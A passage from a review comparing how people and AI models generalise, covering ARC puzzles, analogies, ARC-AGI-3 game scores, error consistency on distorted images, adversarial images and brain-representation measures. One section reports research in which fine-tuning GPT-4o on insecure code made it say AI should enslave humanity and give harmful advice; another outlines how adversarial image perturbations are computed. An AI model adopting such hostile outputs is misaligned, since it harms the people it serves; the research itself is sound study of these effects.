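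When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy instead understated how human-like the models' abstractions were. With programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of these puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, while Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and produced the right grid for 5.8%. In Ilievski and colleagues' terms, the models often had the right product (the rule) but failed to apply it, partly because they misread the size of the grid.

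Another way to check a rule is to apply it many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 ideas, with ten test grids for each puzzle instead of three. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model with 63% accuracy either knew a puzzle's rule or didn't, it would get all ten grids right on about 63% of the puzzles. If its successes were scattered at random, it would do so on about 1% (0.63 to the power of ten). The actual result lies between these two figures, so the models often had a rule that worked on only some grids, or had the right rule but applied it unreliably. Their scores also varied with the idea being tested, and Qwen3.5-27B got 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but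 33% on counting. Human answers to the same puzzles would show whether people share this pattern of strengths.

### Changed alphabets and new combinations

Letter-string analogies are a simpler way to test whether a system has grasped a rule or is only matching a familiar pattern. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", what should "i j k" change to? Most people say "i j l", because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Beger and colleagues describe a 2023 study which found that GPT-3 matched people on such problems. They also describe later work, by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell and by others, which found that variations that made no difference to people's performance worsened that of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

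Lewis and Mitchell mainly varied the problems by changing the alphabet. Suppose the solver is told that the alphabet begins b, f, k, a, m. If "b f k" changes to "b f a", then "f k a" should change to "f k m", since m now follows a. A solver that falls back on the usual alphabet will answer "f k b". People's accuracy held up fairly well as the alphabet differed more from the usual one, while the models' accuracy fell.

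Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who wrote the 2023 study, replied that the models might understand the analogy but lose track of positions in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to keep count, it did about as well as people. As with the ConceptARC pictures, the dispute is over whether a model fails to find the rule or fails to apply it. The models tested date from before reasoning training became common, so these results are poor evidence about the systems of 2026.

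People can also combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who knows how to "skip" and what "twice" means can immediately understand "skip twice". In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that neural networks of the time often couldn't do the equivalent. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, they tested people and a network on an invented language. "Dax" might stand for a red circle and "wif" for a green one, while "fep" after a word meant showing its circle three times. After a few examples, participants had to translate new combinations.

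Twenty-five people learned an invented grammar from examples and used it to translate words into circles. They gave exactly the intended answer about 80% of the time. Their errors followed patterns, such as translating each word into one circle, or keeping the circles in the order of the words when the grammar required a different one. Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on thousands of invented grammars so that it could learn a new one from examples. It then matched people's accuracy and made similar errors.

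Lake and Baroni's network is one of the clearest cases of a machine matching both human success and human mistakes in generalisation, but they designed its training for this purpose and included human-like errors in it. The network also did badly on combinations much longer than those it had trained on. The result refutes the old argument that neural networks can't combine parts systematically, but it doesn't show that ordinary training leads them to do so in a human way.

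### Games without instructions

Unlike all of these tests, in which someone else chooses the examples, ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to find its own. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player must try actions, work out what they do and guess the goal. People can solve every game, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

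According to R&D World, every leading model tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described three ways models failed to generalise. They noticed what an action did but drew no general rule from it, mistook the game for one they knew from training, or won a level without learning anything they could use in the next one.

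By September the results had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one setup and 62.7% with another. In a run with the higher-scoring setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. R&D World reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions on average, or about 48 for every 100 a person takes.

The newest results are from 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with their developers' own setups. With the standard setup, they scored 70.3% and 49.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at 81.2%.

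The harness is the software that passes moves and information between the model and the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The developers' version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains from these two changes with an earlier model. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) credits the harness for the near-perfect result.

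For a comparison with people, though, the developers' harness seems fairer, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking two moves ago. The standard harness is meant for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

These scores show that the best models can work out an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as people, but not that they do it in the same way. A player that needs half as many moves as a person is above human level, and to that extent not human-like. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned each game into logical rules and tracked it in a compact shorthand of its own, which few people would do. A test of similarity would have to compare which actions people and models try first, which wrong theories they form and when they give those theories up.

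In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the model impressive but says the key open question is how robust its ability to build such symbolic models is. He expects it to have more trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### How much experience each needs

Astra learned each game in few moves, but only after training on a very large amount of text. People also bring a lot of experience to a new game, but they have encountered far fewer words. A common estimate is that a child has met about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model Centaur is built on, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is around 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

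Comparing word counts somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn. Children also see, touch, move and ask questions, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution, which no word count includes. There is no agreed way to convert these advantages into words, but the correction would have to be very large to close a gap of five orders of magnitude.

Some experiments instead train the machine on less data. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with the words spoken to the child. The network learned to connect many words with the right objects. When it had to pick which of four pictures matched a word, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The result suggests that a child's experience contains enough information to learn some words without built-in knowledge of language.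 Matching pictures to a few dozen words is a small part of what a two-year-old can do.

The kind of experience matters as well as the amount. Mondorf and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on puzzles from their generator, without any internet text. The better one got 18% of the test grids right overall, but 39% on puzzles about what is inside or outside something. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which had general training, got 34% on those puzzles.

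A claim about data efficiency should specify whether it counts only the examples in the new task or also everything the learner has experienced before. Current models can match or outperform people if only the new examples count. When earlier experience is included, people need far less language than models do, and no result in this area shows a machine acquiring an adult's range of abilities from a childhood's worth of language.

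### From one narrow task to everything else

A model's inductive bias has practical consequences when developers train it further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with code that has security holes, without mentioning them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the new model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity, or gave harmful advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

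As with the red square, two rules fit all 6,000 examples: "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "act against the person you are talking to". They lead to different behaviour only on questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The code was the same but no longer suggested ill will, and training on it did not produce the broad misbehaviour.

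Betley and colleagues compared models only with other models, so they didn't test whether people would extend the training in the same way. The nearest human evidence is a survey, conducted before publication, in which experts found the result highly unexpected. The survey measured how well people can predict a model, which is relevant to safety, but not how people themselves generalise.

Comparing people and models directly would be awkward. Researchers could pay programmers to plant security holes for weeks and then ask them about unrelated matters, but the programmers would know it was a job and could keep it separate from the rest of their lives. A model being fine-tuned has no such separate life. It would be easier to show people the code examples and ask how whoever wrote the code would answer the unrelated questions.

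If people also expected hostility from that author, the model's generalisation would resemble a human judgement about character. That would fit the proposal by Marks and colleagues that training selects among the characters a model can simulate. It wouldn't mean that a person who wrote the code would become hostile, because judging someone to be malicious is different from becoming malicious.

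## Do machines fail on the same inputs as people?

A system that has learned the right rule may still fail to apply it when an input is blurred, noisy or strangely worded. A robust system keeps working on such inputs, whereas a system that is robust in a human way works and fails on the same inputs as people. A camera that reads number plates in fog too thick for any driver is more robust than a driver, and this makes it less human-like.

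Researchers test robustness with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ systematically from a system's training data. Accuracy on these inputs shows how often a machine fails. To learn whether it fails on the same inputs as people, researchers have to test both on the same set and compare their answers to each input.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a person and a machine each recognise 80 out of 100 blurred photographs, and they are either both right or both wrong on 80 of the 100. By chance alone, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

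Error consistency measures how far the real agreement exceeds this figure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In our example, the score is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The person and the machine share ten mistakes, where chance predicts four. A score of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same photographs, 0 that their mistakes overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative score that they overlap less than that.

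*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation of error consistency. If two observers are equally accurate, their error consistency is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same level of agreement. For example, a machine that copied the person's answer three times out of eight would score 0.375.

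Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers the observers give. If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and the machine takes it for a chair, the photograph still counts as an agreement. Misclassification agreement uses only the items that both observers get wrong and measures how often they give the same wrong answer, again corrected for chance. If the person and machine give the same wrong label on five of their ten shared mistakes, and one match is expected by chance, the score is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44.

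Like other matches in behaviour, high scores on both measures would not prove that a machine uses the same method as a person. Geirhos and colleagues argue that low scores are more informative, because two observers who used the same method should find the same items hard.

### Seventeen kinds of distorted picture

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, model-vs-human, which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) describe in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 90 people in a darkened laboratory, in 85,120 trials. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The 17 sets of pictures included sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise, low contrast or false colours. The researchers also gave the same pictures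 to 52 image models.

The best models were more accurate than people, averaged over all 17 sets. Training on more pictures helped most, more than advances in design did. But the models' mistakes still differed from people's. Most models failed on the same pictures as one another, even when their designs and training methods were quite different. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) also found that machines' mistakes resemble other machines' more than people's. People in that study were less accurate overall but did better than the machines on some pictures, such as those the machines disagreed on.

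On five of the 17 sets of distorted images (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflict), people were generally more accurate than models, and more accurate models made more human-like mistakes. On the other 12, where models had overtaken people, the more accurate models' mistakes were no more human-like. Becoming more robust therefore seems to make a model more human-like while its accuracy is catching up with people's, but not necessarily after it has overtaken them.

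The people in this comparison saw each picture only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues chose the short exposure because most of the networks process a picture in a single pass, and they accept that people might do better with more time.

The scores are also noisy. When Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 results, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models did not. In their simulations, an error consistency score based on 400 trials had a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. A claim that one image model is slightly more human-like than another therefore deserves little weight unless it comes with a confidence interval.

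### A scale of human difficulty

Averaging over 17 sets also hides how hard each picture was. Each distortion has its own units, so we can't tell from the units alone which level of contrast is as bad as a blur of five pixels. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put the distortions on one scale by measuring how much each one worsens people's performance.

They took 14 of the 17 sets and treated each strength of each distortion as a separate condition, which gave 65. For each condition, they converted people's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a condition is then

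(average logit on the distorted pictures − average logit on undistorted ones) / standard deviation on undistorted ones

On undistorted pictures, the average logit was about 2.14 (89% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. If a distortion cut everyone's accuracy to 50%, the logit would be 0 and the score would be (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. This score defines "out-of-distribution" (OOD) by what is unusual for people, while the ordinary definition depends on a particular model's training data.

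Xu and colleagues used statistical clustering to sort the conditions into four groups: almost undistorted, mildly distorted, severely distorted and extreme. In the extreme group, people were guessing, so their mistakes had no consistent pattern for a machine to match. The researchers left that group out of the comparison and warn that earlier studies may have drawn poor conclusions by including such conditions.

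None of the 31 models matched people as closely as people matched one another. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers under mild distortion, but transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, were closer to people under severe distortion. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order, but its abstract and detailed results agree on this one. Models trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, were among the closest to people at both levels.

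Design may not explain all of this. The captioned models had far more training data than most of the others, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of design and training. Each condition also had only four human participants.

Models looked more human-like on misclassification agreement. Under mild distortion, several came close to the human baseline, meaning that when they and people both failed, they often chose the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion can create a "false lead" by obscuring the real object and making it look more like a particular other one. Under severe distortion, people shared fewer of these false leads with one another and with machines.

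### When greater robustness means less human-likeness

Robustness and human-likeness conflict partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a person recognises 80% of some distorted pictures and a machine recognises 95%. Even if the person also fails on every picture the machine gets wrong, they agree on only 85% of the pictures. They would agree on 77% by chance, so their error consistency is at most (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. A perfect machine would score exactly 0, because it makes no mistakes that could overlap with the person's.

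This cap may explain some of the results above. Vision transformers were often highly accurate on the easier pictures, which by itself would lower their error consistency with people. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right half the time. Under their model of copied answers, the score on such pictures measures how much a machine copies people, regardless of its accuracy.

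The rest of the conflict is about what information machines use to recognise objects. A machine that recognises an object in a picture where people can't must be relying on something that people miss or ignore. The clearest example is *LAION-C*, by Li, Klein and colleagues (2025). They argue that blur and noise no longer make good OOD tests, because the huge web picture collections used in training already contain plenty of both. So they invented six stranger distortions and compared models with 19 people who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

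The table gives the percentage of pictures recognised by people and by the best model, a version of an image network called EVA.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Short vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Digital "glitches" | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
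| Overlaid stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

EVA beat the best person overall, but its advantage over people was very uneven. It was about level with the average person on mosaics and glitches and far ahead on checkerboards and geometric shapes. At the highest strength, the stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models succeeded by using what remained of the background. A system that correctly infers a fish from a patch of water isn't recognising the fish as a person would.

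Error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models on older pictures. A chart in the same paper shows a range of 0.15 to 0.45 instead. Only one person viewed each picture, so there is no human-human baseline to show how high a score to expect. Li and colleagues conclude that better performance on such tests used to indicate progress towards human vision but now indicates less human-like vision.

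Removing detail from a model's input images can also make the model more human-like. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the model-vs-human pictures before showing them to a version of CLIP. The people's answers still came from the original, sharper pictures.

| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
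| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring the pictures lowered the model's accuracy by six percentage points but made its mistakes much more like people's. It also raised the model's shape bias from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. Wolff and colleagues explain that the eye and the early stages of vision also remove fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. The blur that worked best roughly matched the detail people lose. This illustrates Firestone's advice to limit machines the way people are limited, and it suggests that some of the gap between machines and people came from giving the machines a sharper picture.

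It also casts doubt on some researchers' earlier view that Imagen, the image generator with a shape bias of 99%, was human-like because it had learned to generate pictures and not just label them. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures for CLIP in the same way, CLIP's error consistency rose to 0.35, above Imagen's.

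Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest error consistency any model could reach on the whole dataset is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. The limit falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. The maximum is higher than the human figure of 0.43 because a model could be designed to match the group as closely as possible, while people differ from one another. No model could maximise both accuracy and human-likeness on these pictures. The blurred model is therefore the better choice for studying human vision, but not for building a driverless car.

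Chatbots that accept pictures make fewer mistakes than older models, but some of their remaining mistakes are unlike people's. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer models made fewer errors of every type it counted when describing scenes. The only type that remained significant suggests that models sometimes use different parts of a picture than people do. In *DistortBench* (2026), people and models had to identify how a picture had been distorted. Both did well on rotated pictures, but when noise removal had made pictures too smooth, people recognised the distortion in 83% of them and models averaged 26%. The human test had only about ten pictures for each distortion, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

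### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine fail. In the best-known example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, though people see no difference. To find such a pattern, an attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the wrong label, adjusts every pixel slightly to raise that probability, and repeats.

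These images may not prove that machines see differently from people. A pattern designed to fool one network often fools others, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether it could also fool people. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, is the source of Firestone's example of cats mistaken for dogs. They used a model of the retina to design patterns that would fool ten networks at once. The changes were large enough to notice but too small to alter what the picture showed. The researchers then flashed the pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds at 38 people, who chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

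A pattern might cause mistakes simply by making a picture harder to see, so the experiment included two controls. In the first, the researchers turned the pattern upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of disturbance the same. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. In the second control, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane with a pattern designed to suggest "dog". They chose the label the pattern suggested more often than they would have by chance.

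With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to check its first impression through feedback connections, which these networks lacked. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may have weaknesses of their own that patterns designed for networks don't trigger.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much fainter changes and didn't rely on a brief flash. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

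*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), the source of the "crossword puzzle" example, tested whether people could guess the label a machine had given to an adversarial image. People did better than chance on visual noise, handwritten digits, natural photographs and 3D objects, which Zhou and Firestone took as evidence that people and machines share some visual features.

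*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes how much people and machines agree on adversarial images. Agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by having only a few labels to choose from. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

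The objection applies most strongly to the guessing experiments. It is weaker for the other two, which compared versions of the same kind of picture and changed only the direction of the pattern. Those two give good evidence that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but not that they fail in the same way. The patterns made by Elsayed and colleagues succeeded 57% to 89% of the time in fooling networks that had not been used to design them, but in people they only shifted decisions that were already difficult.

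Developers can make a network more resistant to adversarial images by training it on them, but this doesn't make it robust in general. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks with different amounts of this training. Networks with more of it relied more on shape, as people do, but coped worse with ordinary distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

### Inputs that only the machine recognises

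An adversarial image looks almost unchanged to people, but a machine responds to it very differently than to the original. Researchers can also look for pairs of inputs that a machine treats as the same although people don't.

Colour scientists use the word "metamers" for lights that differ physically but look identical. A screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and people can't distinguish it from pure yellow light. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Nature Neuroscience*. They recorded how one layer of a network responded to a natural picture, for example a photograph of a bird. Then they started from random noise and adjusted it until that layer responded in almost the same way. Everything later in the network depends on that layer, so the network should also label the new picture "bird", and they checked that it did.

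If the network ignores the same differences as people, people should see a bird too. They usually did when the pictures were matched at an early layer. Most pictures matched at late layers looked like noise or meaningless texture, and people's accuracy fell close to chance. Tests of networks that recognise speech gave the same result. The test was quite lenient, since people only had to name the object or word, not find the two versions indistinguishable.

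Other networks also often failed to recognise these metamers. So although networks tend to make the same mistakes on distorted photographs, each ignores differences that affect the others. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but didn't close the gap between people and networks.

Metamers are an especially useful test because a highly accurate network can still fail it. But these images are very unlikely to occur naturally, so they show more about what a network has learned to ignore than about how often it will fail in use.

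### Rewording and irrelevant details

For a language model, the equivalent of a distorted picture is a question that has been reworded or had an irrelevant detail added. Many studies have shown that such edits alter models' answers, but few have tested people on the same changed questions.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested. The researchers took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. But psychologists had found decades earlier that extra information in word problems also lowers schoolchildren's accuracy. The researchers didn't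 test people, so we can't tell whether the models were more distractible than people or distractible in a similar way.

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested both language models and people in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They varied what an argument was about, which doesn't affect whether it is logically valid. For example, many people accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since dogs also need water and aren't flowers. Models and people were both more accurate when the logical answer agreed with common beliefs. On a harder task, choosing cards to test a rule, large models did much better than people and made different mistakes.

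Survey questions provide another comparison, because researchers have known for decades which changes of wording affect people. For instance, people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. In 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine language models on several such changes, and on typing errors that have little effect on people's answers. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern. Even models whose answers shifted in the same direction as people's were often sensitive to the typing errors too. Researchers who tested only the wording changes could have mistaken this general instability for a human-like bias.

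In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found a similar difference in moral advice. They gave models and 474 people moral dilemmas in two wordings, with "yes" meaning acting in one and not acting in the other. Most of the models were biased towards "no" under both wordings, so their advice depended on the wording. People showed no such bias. Cheung and colleagues traced the bias to post-training, so the models probably did not pick it up from human writing.

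## Are a machine's internal representations like those in a human brain?

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers also compare their internal representations. They record how a brain and a network respond to the same inputs, then measure how similarly the two represent those inputs. According to *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, networks predict brain activity so well that scientists often consider them the leading models of some brain functions, especially in vision. But a network can predict a brain's activity without representing the world in the same way, and some measures are much better than others at detecting when this happens.

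### From a picture to a score

Most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. A typical comparison has five steps:

1. People in the scanner look at a set of pictures, usually several times each, so that researchers can average out some of the noise.
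2. The researchers estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each picture and group the voxels into regions. One region, V1, is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and it responds to simple features such as edges.
3. They give the same pictures to a network and record its activations, the numbers that the units in each layer produce.
4. Using some of the pictures, they find the layer that best matches each region.
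5. They score that layer on the remaining pictures.

Researchers can't compare a model's activations with brain responses one by one, because there is no reason for the fifth unit in a layer to correspond to the fifth voxel in V1, and there are usually more of one than the other. The two most common measures solve this problem differently.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares which pictures two systems treat as similar. The dissimilarity of two pictures is usually 1 minus the correlation between the responses they produce. Suppose three voxels respond to a cat with strengths 1, 2 and 3, and to a dog with 2, 3 and 4. The pattern is the same, so the correlation is 1 and the dissimilarity is 0, even though the dog produced more activity overall. If the voxels respond to a car with 3, 2 and 1, the pattern is reversed, so the car's dissimilarity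 to the cat is 2, the maximum.

A real region has hundreds of voxels and gives less extreme results, such as these invented ones:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Car | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only three of these numbers matter, because the table is symmetrical and every picture is identical to itself. We can do the same calculation for two networks and compare the results.

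| Pair | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dog and car | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A network's RSA score is the correlation between its column and the brain's. The brain's values differ from their average by −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and network A's differ from theirs by −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying the matching differences and adding the products gives 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.23. Dividing this by √(0.38 × 0.14), where 0.38 and 0.14 are the sums of the squared differences, gives 0.997, an almost perfect score. In network B, the cat and the car are the most similar pair, perhaps because the two photographs have the same background, so its score is −0.40.

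Real tests use many more pictures. With 102 of them, each column has 5,151 pairs.

### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the response of each voxel:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations and w₁ to wₙ are weights. Researchers choose the weights that best predict responses to one set of pictures, then use them to predict responses to new pictures. The score is often R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the mean squared error from always guessing the average response. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

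Linear predictivity is a lenient measure because its weights are fitted. Suppose network B has one unit that responds to animals and a hundred that respond to the background. The background dominates its dissimilarities, so its RSA score is low. But if a voxel responds to animals, researchers can predict it perfectly by giving the animal unit a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. A high linear predictivity score therefore shows that a network contains the information needed to predict the brain, but most of what the network represents may still have no counterpart in the brain.

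Some leniency is reasonable, since even two people's voxels don't correspond one to one. But fitting the weights takes a lot of data. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 170 people thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. Each person saw only about 23 objects per task, which was too few to fit useful weights, so the study used RSA.

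### Odd-one-out judgements

Researchers can also infer how people represent things from the choices they make, without using a scanner. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs. Someone who picks the car from our three pictures implies that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. If a wolf replaced the car, the same person might pick the cat, so the third picture helps determine which similarities matter.

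One dataset, THINGS, has about 4.5 million such choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object. Those objects form more than a billion possible triplets, and people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them. Researchers therefore estimate the human representation by assigning each object a list of numbers, then adjusting the numbers until the objects with the most similar lists are the ones people tend to keep together. Many of the numbers turn out to have an obvious meaning, such as how metallic or food-related an object is.

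To test a network, we find the two pictures in each triplet that produce the most similar activations and count the third as the network's odd one out. Network A would pick the car, as most people would, and network B would pick the dog. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People agree with one another on only about two-thirds of these triplets, so we can't expect any network to do much better than that.

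Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) used this test and two other sets of similarity judgements in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. They found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched people. Its training data and objective (what the training rewarded) mattered much more. Networks trained on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet matched people better. Networks represented animals and food much as people do, but not objects related to sport or royalty.

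A linear transformation fitted to one set of judgements also improved the match to the other two sets. The networks evidently contained much of the information people use but weighted it differently, as network B does with its animal unit.

However, fitting a transformation makes it harder to tell which network is most like people. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this by fitting 20 vision models to the THINGS judgements, using each model in turn to generate artificial judgements, and then fitting all 20 to the artificial data. Even with millions of artificial judgements, the model that generated the data fitted it best less than 80% of the time. So if one model fits human data only slightly better than another, that is weak evidence that it is more like people.

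### Brain benchmarks near their limit

Feather and colleagues applied the brain-to-brain baseline of their NeuroAI Turing Test to a classic set of recordings from macaque monkeys looking at objects. A network based on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, already predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as one monkey's neurons predicted another's. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers have largely exhausted this dataset. But they show the result for only one network and only for linear mappings, the lenient kind of measure. The baseline also changed with the flexibility of the mapping.

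Höfling and colleagues published a much broader comparison in April 2026. They used brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips and divided the visual cortex into 19 regions. Their 47 models included 26 copies of one network, trained on the same indoor scenes for different tasks, such as estimating depth or finding edges. The rest included ordinary image classifiers, CLIP, video models and VGGT, which reconstructs scenes in three dimensions.

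The models in the V-JEPA 2 family, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, did best overall on both measures. By linear predictivity, the best models reached or passed the human baseline, which is the similarity between two people's brains, in almost every region, but by RSA they did not. The best V-JEPA 2 model's RSA score was 86% of the baseline in V6, a region involved in processing motion, but only 57% in V1 and 30% in a region that responds to faces.

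Whether these models pass the NeuroAI Turing Test depends on the measure. The RSA result is better evidence about representation because RSA can't leave out most of a network's activity. But the human baseline is also low. V-JEPA 2's raw RSA score in V1 was 0.22, which implies that two people's brains scored only about 0.39 when compared with each other.

Höfling and colleagues treated a model as tied with the best one for a brain region if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. Most regions had several tied models, including ones with different designs, training data and objectives. Data from more than ten people might break some of these ties. But if such different models can score about the same, the score is little help in identifying what makes a model brain-like.

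### Relations between regions

Höfling and colleagues proposed a further test called alignment pattern analysis. A region of one person's brain resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others. V1, for example, should resemble the other person's V1 and its neighbours more than regions that respond to faces. A model of V1 should show the same pattern.

The researchers take the model layer that best matches a region, score it against all 19 regions, and correlate the resulting profile with the profile from human brains. Here is an invented example with three regions:

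| Compared with | Another person's V1 | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V2, next to V1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Face region | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

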